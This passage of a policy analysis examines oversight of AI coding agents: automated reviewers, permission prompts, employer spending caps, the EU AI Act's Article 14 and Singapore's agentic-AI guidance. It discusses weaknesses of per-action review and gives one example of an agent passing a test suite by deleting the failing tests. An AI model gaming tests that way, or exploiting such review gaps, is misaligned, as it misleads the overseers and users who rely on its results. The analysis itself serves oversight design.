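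Wang and colleagues also argue that some decisions depend on facts the user never mentioned, which no reviewer can work out. In April 2026, they surveyed 21 agent products and found none that relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. Some products now do, but the argument still holds. Kiro and Visual Studio Code can ask the user for the missing fact. This helps if the user is present and answers carefully, but people in Yan's experiment approved about half of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

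A harder problem to fix is that the reviewer judges one action at a time. It may correctly approve every action in a task that has become too expensive, that someone else has already finished or that the user no longer wants. When a Claude Code sub-agent finishes, the reviewer does check everything it did for dangerous behaviour and adds a warning to the sub-agent's report if something seems wrong, but the warning goes to the main agent. Advanced Autopilot's model considers the whole task, but only to decide whether it is complete. A budget checkpoint could let a person decide whether the task should continue, without bringing back prompts for single actions.

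Automated review also gives people fewer chances to notice what an agent is doing. Someone who approves a harmless command may see that the agent is searching the wrong folder, even though the prompt was about permission. An engineering manager at Garner Health told Vorwerck that employees no longer "have to monitor their agents for hours on end". An engineer at Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes to review.

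Defenders of auto mode can answer that most of the lost opportunities for review had little value, since people approved 97% of prompts and caught few of the planted commands. Reviewing three finished changes may also be a better use of an engineer's attention than reviewing hundreds of commands. An engineer at Gusto still goes back to checking each tool call when the agent works on production systems, which Anthropic also recommends. No published study has measured whether people spend the time they save on reviewing finished work more carefully or on starting more agents. The Nuro engineer usually runs three or four sessions at once.

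## Why spending caps, employers and the law keep some limits in place

While products were loosening or removing pauses, many companies began to limit what their staff could spend on agents. Most of these limits cover everything a person or company spends in a day or month, so they are much looser than a budget for one run. Some employers can also forbid the settings that skip permission prompts, and European law will soon require human oversight of certain AI systems. Neither these controls nor the law is specifically about budgets.

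### Who pays for a pause and who pays for an overrun

Developers have a reason to remove pauses from their own runs, because they lose a night's progress when an agent stops at 2 a.m. The employer usually pays for whatever the agent wastes if it keeps running, so the employer has a reason to limit total spending. Suppose the agent that keeps retrying the flaky test costs $4 an hour. Letting it run from 2 a.m. until 9 a.m. wastes $28, and many developers would risk that to avoid finding a half-finished job in the morning. But a company with 5,000 developers who each have one such night a month would lose $140,000 a month.

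A company's incentive to limit the agent it sells depends on its pricing. A long run costs the company money under a flat subscription, but earns it more under usage-based pricing because the customer pays for the extra usage. This fits Cursor's decision to raise its tool-call limit only for customers whose longer runs used up more of their allowance.

Citi, a bank that buys AI services, seems to have reacted to the same change. *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets* (Nolan, 2026) summarises a 404 Media report that Citi's billing moved from a flat rate to usage-based pricing in June 2026. On June 24, the bank switched off several of the Claude and ChatGPT models that used the most credits.

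People outside the company bear some of the damage. If an agent mishandles a job application, the applicant may miss out on the job but has no access to the agent's settings. The employer has a financial reason to protect applicants only if it expects complaints, lawsuits or lost business. This is an argument for legal rules.

### Companies that capped spending after an overrun

Uber is the best-documented case. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the company had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after encouraging their use with a leaderboard that ranked teams by usage. Willison (2026) found this unsurprising because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

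Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported in June that Uber limits each employee to $1,500 per month for each agentic coding tool. Someone who uses both Cursor and Claude Code can spend $3,000 per month. Employees can track their use on a dashboard and ask for permission to exceed the cap, according to *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* (Lung, 2026).

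$1,500 is a very loose limit on any one run. At $4 an hour, it pays for 375 hours of work, or more than two weeks without a break. In the worked example on review intervals, a perfect reviewer would have checked the agent about 129 times in that time.

*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists Meta and AT&T alongside Uber as companies that introduced caps. *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) reports that in October Apple cut some engineers' daily allowance from $300 to $200. Over 21 working days, $200 a day comes to $4,200, so Apple's limit may be more generous than Uber's even though it resets more often.

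A daily limit is better than a monthly one at stopping a runaway agent. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, chief executive of Maxio, caught the waste while out at dinner one weekend. A limit of $200 a day would have kept the loss to about $400 over two days. Uber's monthly limit would have allowed all of it if the employee had spent less than $500 so far that month.

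*AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) describes a leaked memo under which the consulting firm Accenture pays centrally for $29 of Claude use per person per month. Anything above that needs authorisation and comes out of a project's budget. Accenture denied that it had set a firm limit and said the $29 illustrated one part of its funding approach.

### Limits on a whole organisation

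An employer can also cap total spending for everyone. Claude Tag, an Anthropic product in public beta, lets people without a Claude account give Claude work in the channels of Slack, a workplace chat service. Claude can also start work that nobody has asked for. Work in channels draws on one company-wide balance, so the person who requests it pays nothing and has little reason to economise.

Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* explains how an administrator sets a monthly cap on this spending. When spending reaches the cap, Claude stops and tells the person who requested the work that it couldn't finish. That person can ask an administrator to raise the cap. Customers on the Team plan have to buy credit before Claude will work in channels, but an Enterprise customer who pays by invoice has no cap until someone sets one.

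The administrator usually isn't the person waiting for the result, so they have less reason to approve more spending, but they may know very little about the work. Anthropic's usage page breaks spending down by channel, and a separate page shows how much came from direct requests, scheduled jobs and work Claude started itself. Neither breakdown would show that an agent had sent a customer the wrong file.

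The timing of the stop also has little to do with what any one agent is doing. A harmless task may stop on the 29th because other teams have used up the month's money, while a runaway agent may have nearly all of it available on the 2nd. The limit resets at the start of each month without anyone reviewing the previous month's spending. Anthropic also lets administrators set limits for individual channels, which helps if each team has its own channel.

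For agents on Microsoft's Azure cloud, Bertram (2026), in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, recommends capping tokens at the gateway that relays an agent's requests to the model, limiting steps in the agent's own code, and setting alerts that go off before the end of the month. The example is an agent that sorts customer support requests. Step limits evidently remain useful to a company that builds its own agent and pays for every step.

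### Cases that don't fit the explanation

Uber encouraged people to use its agents more even though it was paying for them. Amazon also had a usage leaderboard, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). So an employer that pays the bill doesn't necessarily want a cap. These companies may have expected the benefits to exceed the cost, or not realised how high it would be. Companies may come to want limits only after an overrun, as individual developers seemed to in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues.

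Some employers may decide that caps do more harm than overruns. Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argues that a company can overspend and recover in the next quarter, but can't recover from being left behind. That is a good argument if heavier use gives a company a lasting advantage. But Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that it was still hard to connect the company's growing use of AI with more useful features for customers.

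Sellers also offer limits that could reduce their own revenue, such as Anthropic's session budgets and GitHub's limit on credits. They probably do this because customers who fear an unlimited bill won't leave an agent running unattended. Both limits are optional, so sellers lose no revenue from customers who don't set them.

Visual Studio Code's default limit of 25 requests is harder to explain. The limit saved Microsoft money when users could press "Continue" without using up another paid request. By July 2026, GitHub was measuring Copilot sessions in credits, but the default was still 25 in August. Microsoft may value the pause for other reasons, or may have left an old setting unchanged.

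### Employers' controls on approvals

A company that forbids its developers to skip permission prompts probably does so because it would suffer if an agent deleted its data or leaked its customers' details. Cost doesn't explain such a rule.

In June 2026, GitHub gave companies a way to stop their users from making Copilot CLI or Visual Studio Code skip permission prompts automatically. According to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, an administrator adds one setting to a file, and Copilot applies it to everyone licensed through the company.

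Administrators can turn off auto mode in Claude Code, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the change also applies to sessions already running. A stricter default limits users less. Under Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, for example, sessions start with manual approval, but users can still switch to auto mode or the bypass setting.

Forbidding the bypass setting restores some review. Switching off auto mode could weaken review, since the automated reviewer caught many more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's experiment. A developer tired of prompts might also turn to the bypass setting unless the employer blocks that too. A company whose staff review carefully may still prefer manual approval, especially if it needs a named employee to be responsible for each action.

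Neither GitHub nor Anthropic appears to have published how many organisations use these controls. Anthropic's count of sessions that start in bypass mode doesn't show how many were run by users whose employers could have forbidden that mode.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how much harm they could do. Its rule on human oversight, Article 14, covers only systems classified as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, education, law enforcement and credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

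An agent that only repairs test suites would normally fall outside these categories, but a general-purpose agent might not. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising promoted them. The guidelines won't be binding even when final. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, human involvement doesn't remove a system's high-risk status, so a provider couldn't avoid the rules by adding an approval prompt.

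Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk uses on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it. According to the law firm Cooley, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in areas such as hiring and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national bodies to check compliance.

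Once the rule applies, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state".

An agent that ranks job applicants would probably not satisfy Article 14 if it paused after spending $20 and showed only the amount and a "Continue" button. The button doesn't help anyone interpret the rankings or reverse a bad one, and the person must be able to intervene before the $20 is spent. Stopping between model requests may also leave the system in an unsafe state, for example if the agent has sent rejections to half the applicants.

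But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve the work at regular intervals. A hiring agent might comply without ever pausing by itself if it displayed its rankings clearly, let staff reverse them and had a working stop button. The article requires people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the organisation acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

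The article also requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they criticise it for requiring awareness instead of regulating the bias itself. Awareness may not be enough, since habituation to warnings is at least partly automatic.

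They also point out that the duty falls on the provider, although automation bias depends partly on how the customer organises the work. A provider can explain the danger, but the customer decides whether one employee reviews 20 decisions a day or 2,000. *Article 26* partly fills this gap by requiring the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

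The rule against rubber-stamping could still be hard to enforce. To prove that someone relied too heavily on a system, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased person would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier note that for many decisions nobody can establish this. A regulator could more easily examine what the interface showed and how much time the reviewer had.

### Singapore's guidance on agents

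Singapore deals with reviewer fatigue in more practical detail, though in guidance rather than law. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the government's digital technology agency, IMDA, advises organisations to require human approval at "significant checkpoints". Its examples are high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set, such as purchases above a certain amount. They don't include an agent's cumulative spending.

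IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and reviewers who know enough about the subject to judge them. A prompt that only asks someone to click to continue would fall well short of this advice. For a complex decision, such as approving a plan, the reviewer may need to edit the proposal instead of just accepting or refusing it. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the reviewer to give a written reason before approving or rejecting.

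Organisations should also audit their reviewers. IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, because few rejections or very short reviews may indicate rubber-stamping. But a low rejection rate is weak evidence by itself, as are the approval rates for permission prompts.

IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if nobody is available to approve it. An enforced budget checkpoint similarly stops a whole run if nobody approves more budget, unless a program renews the budget automatically.

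The framework includes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, as a case study. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language before asking for approval. Approval to edit files expires at the end of the session, but approval of a shell command is permanent for that project or command, so those prompts become rarer. To compensate, CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command looks suspicious, even if the user has approved similar ones.

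### Why a spending cap is a weak safety check

Whoever raises a spending cap has to decide whether more work is worth the money. An agent can be worth its cost and still do something dangerous. For example, a manager who sees that an agent has completed 60 useful code changes for $1,400 has a good financial reason to approve another $500, but may not know that one of the changes exposed customer data.

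Judging agents by cost can favour the worse one. Suppose one agent gets a test suite to pass for $3 by deleting the failing tests, while another spends $9 repairing the code. Someone who compares only price and test results will prefer the first.

Tight caps might also discourage checking. If a second agent reviews the first one's work, both may draw on the same allowance, so a developer close to the limit has a reason to skip the review. Caps could lead to more mistakes too, if they push developers to use cheaper models. Citi warned its staff to choose less powerful models unless they really needed more powerful ones. No one seems to have published measurements of how spending caps affect checking or mistakes.

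A cap limits harm that grows with spending, such as an agent sending thousands of unwanted emails. But an employee who stays below a cap of $1,500 a month never has to ask for more, so the cap doesn't prompt anyone to look at that employee's agents.

When someone asks to exceed the spending cap, the employer could also conduct a safety review. Uber already has a process for such requests, and a process like that could require a list of what the agent changed and what it sent outside the company. The approver would have to understand that list, and a finance manager who could judge the price probably couldn't judge the code. Under an arrangement like the one in Accenture's memo, where extra spending comes from a project's budget, the approver could be a project lead who knows the work.
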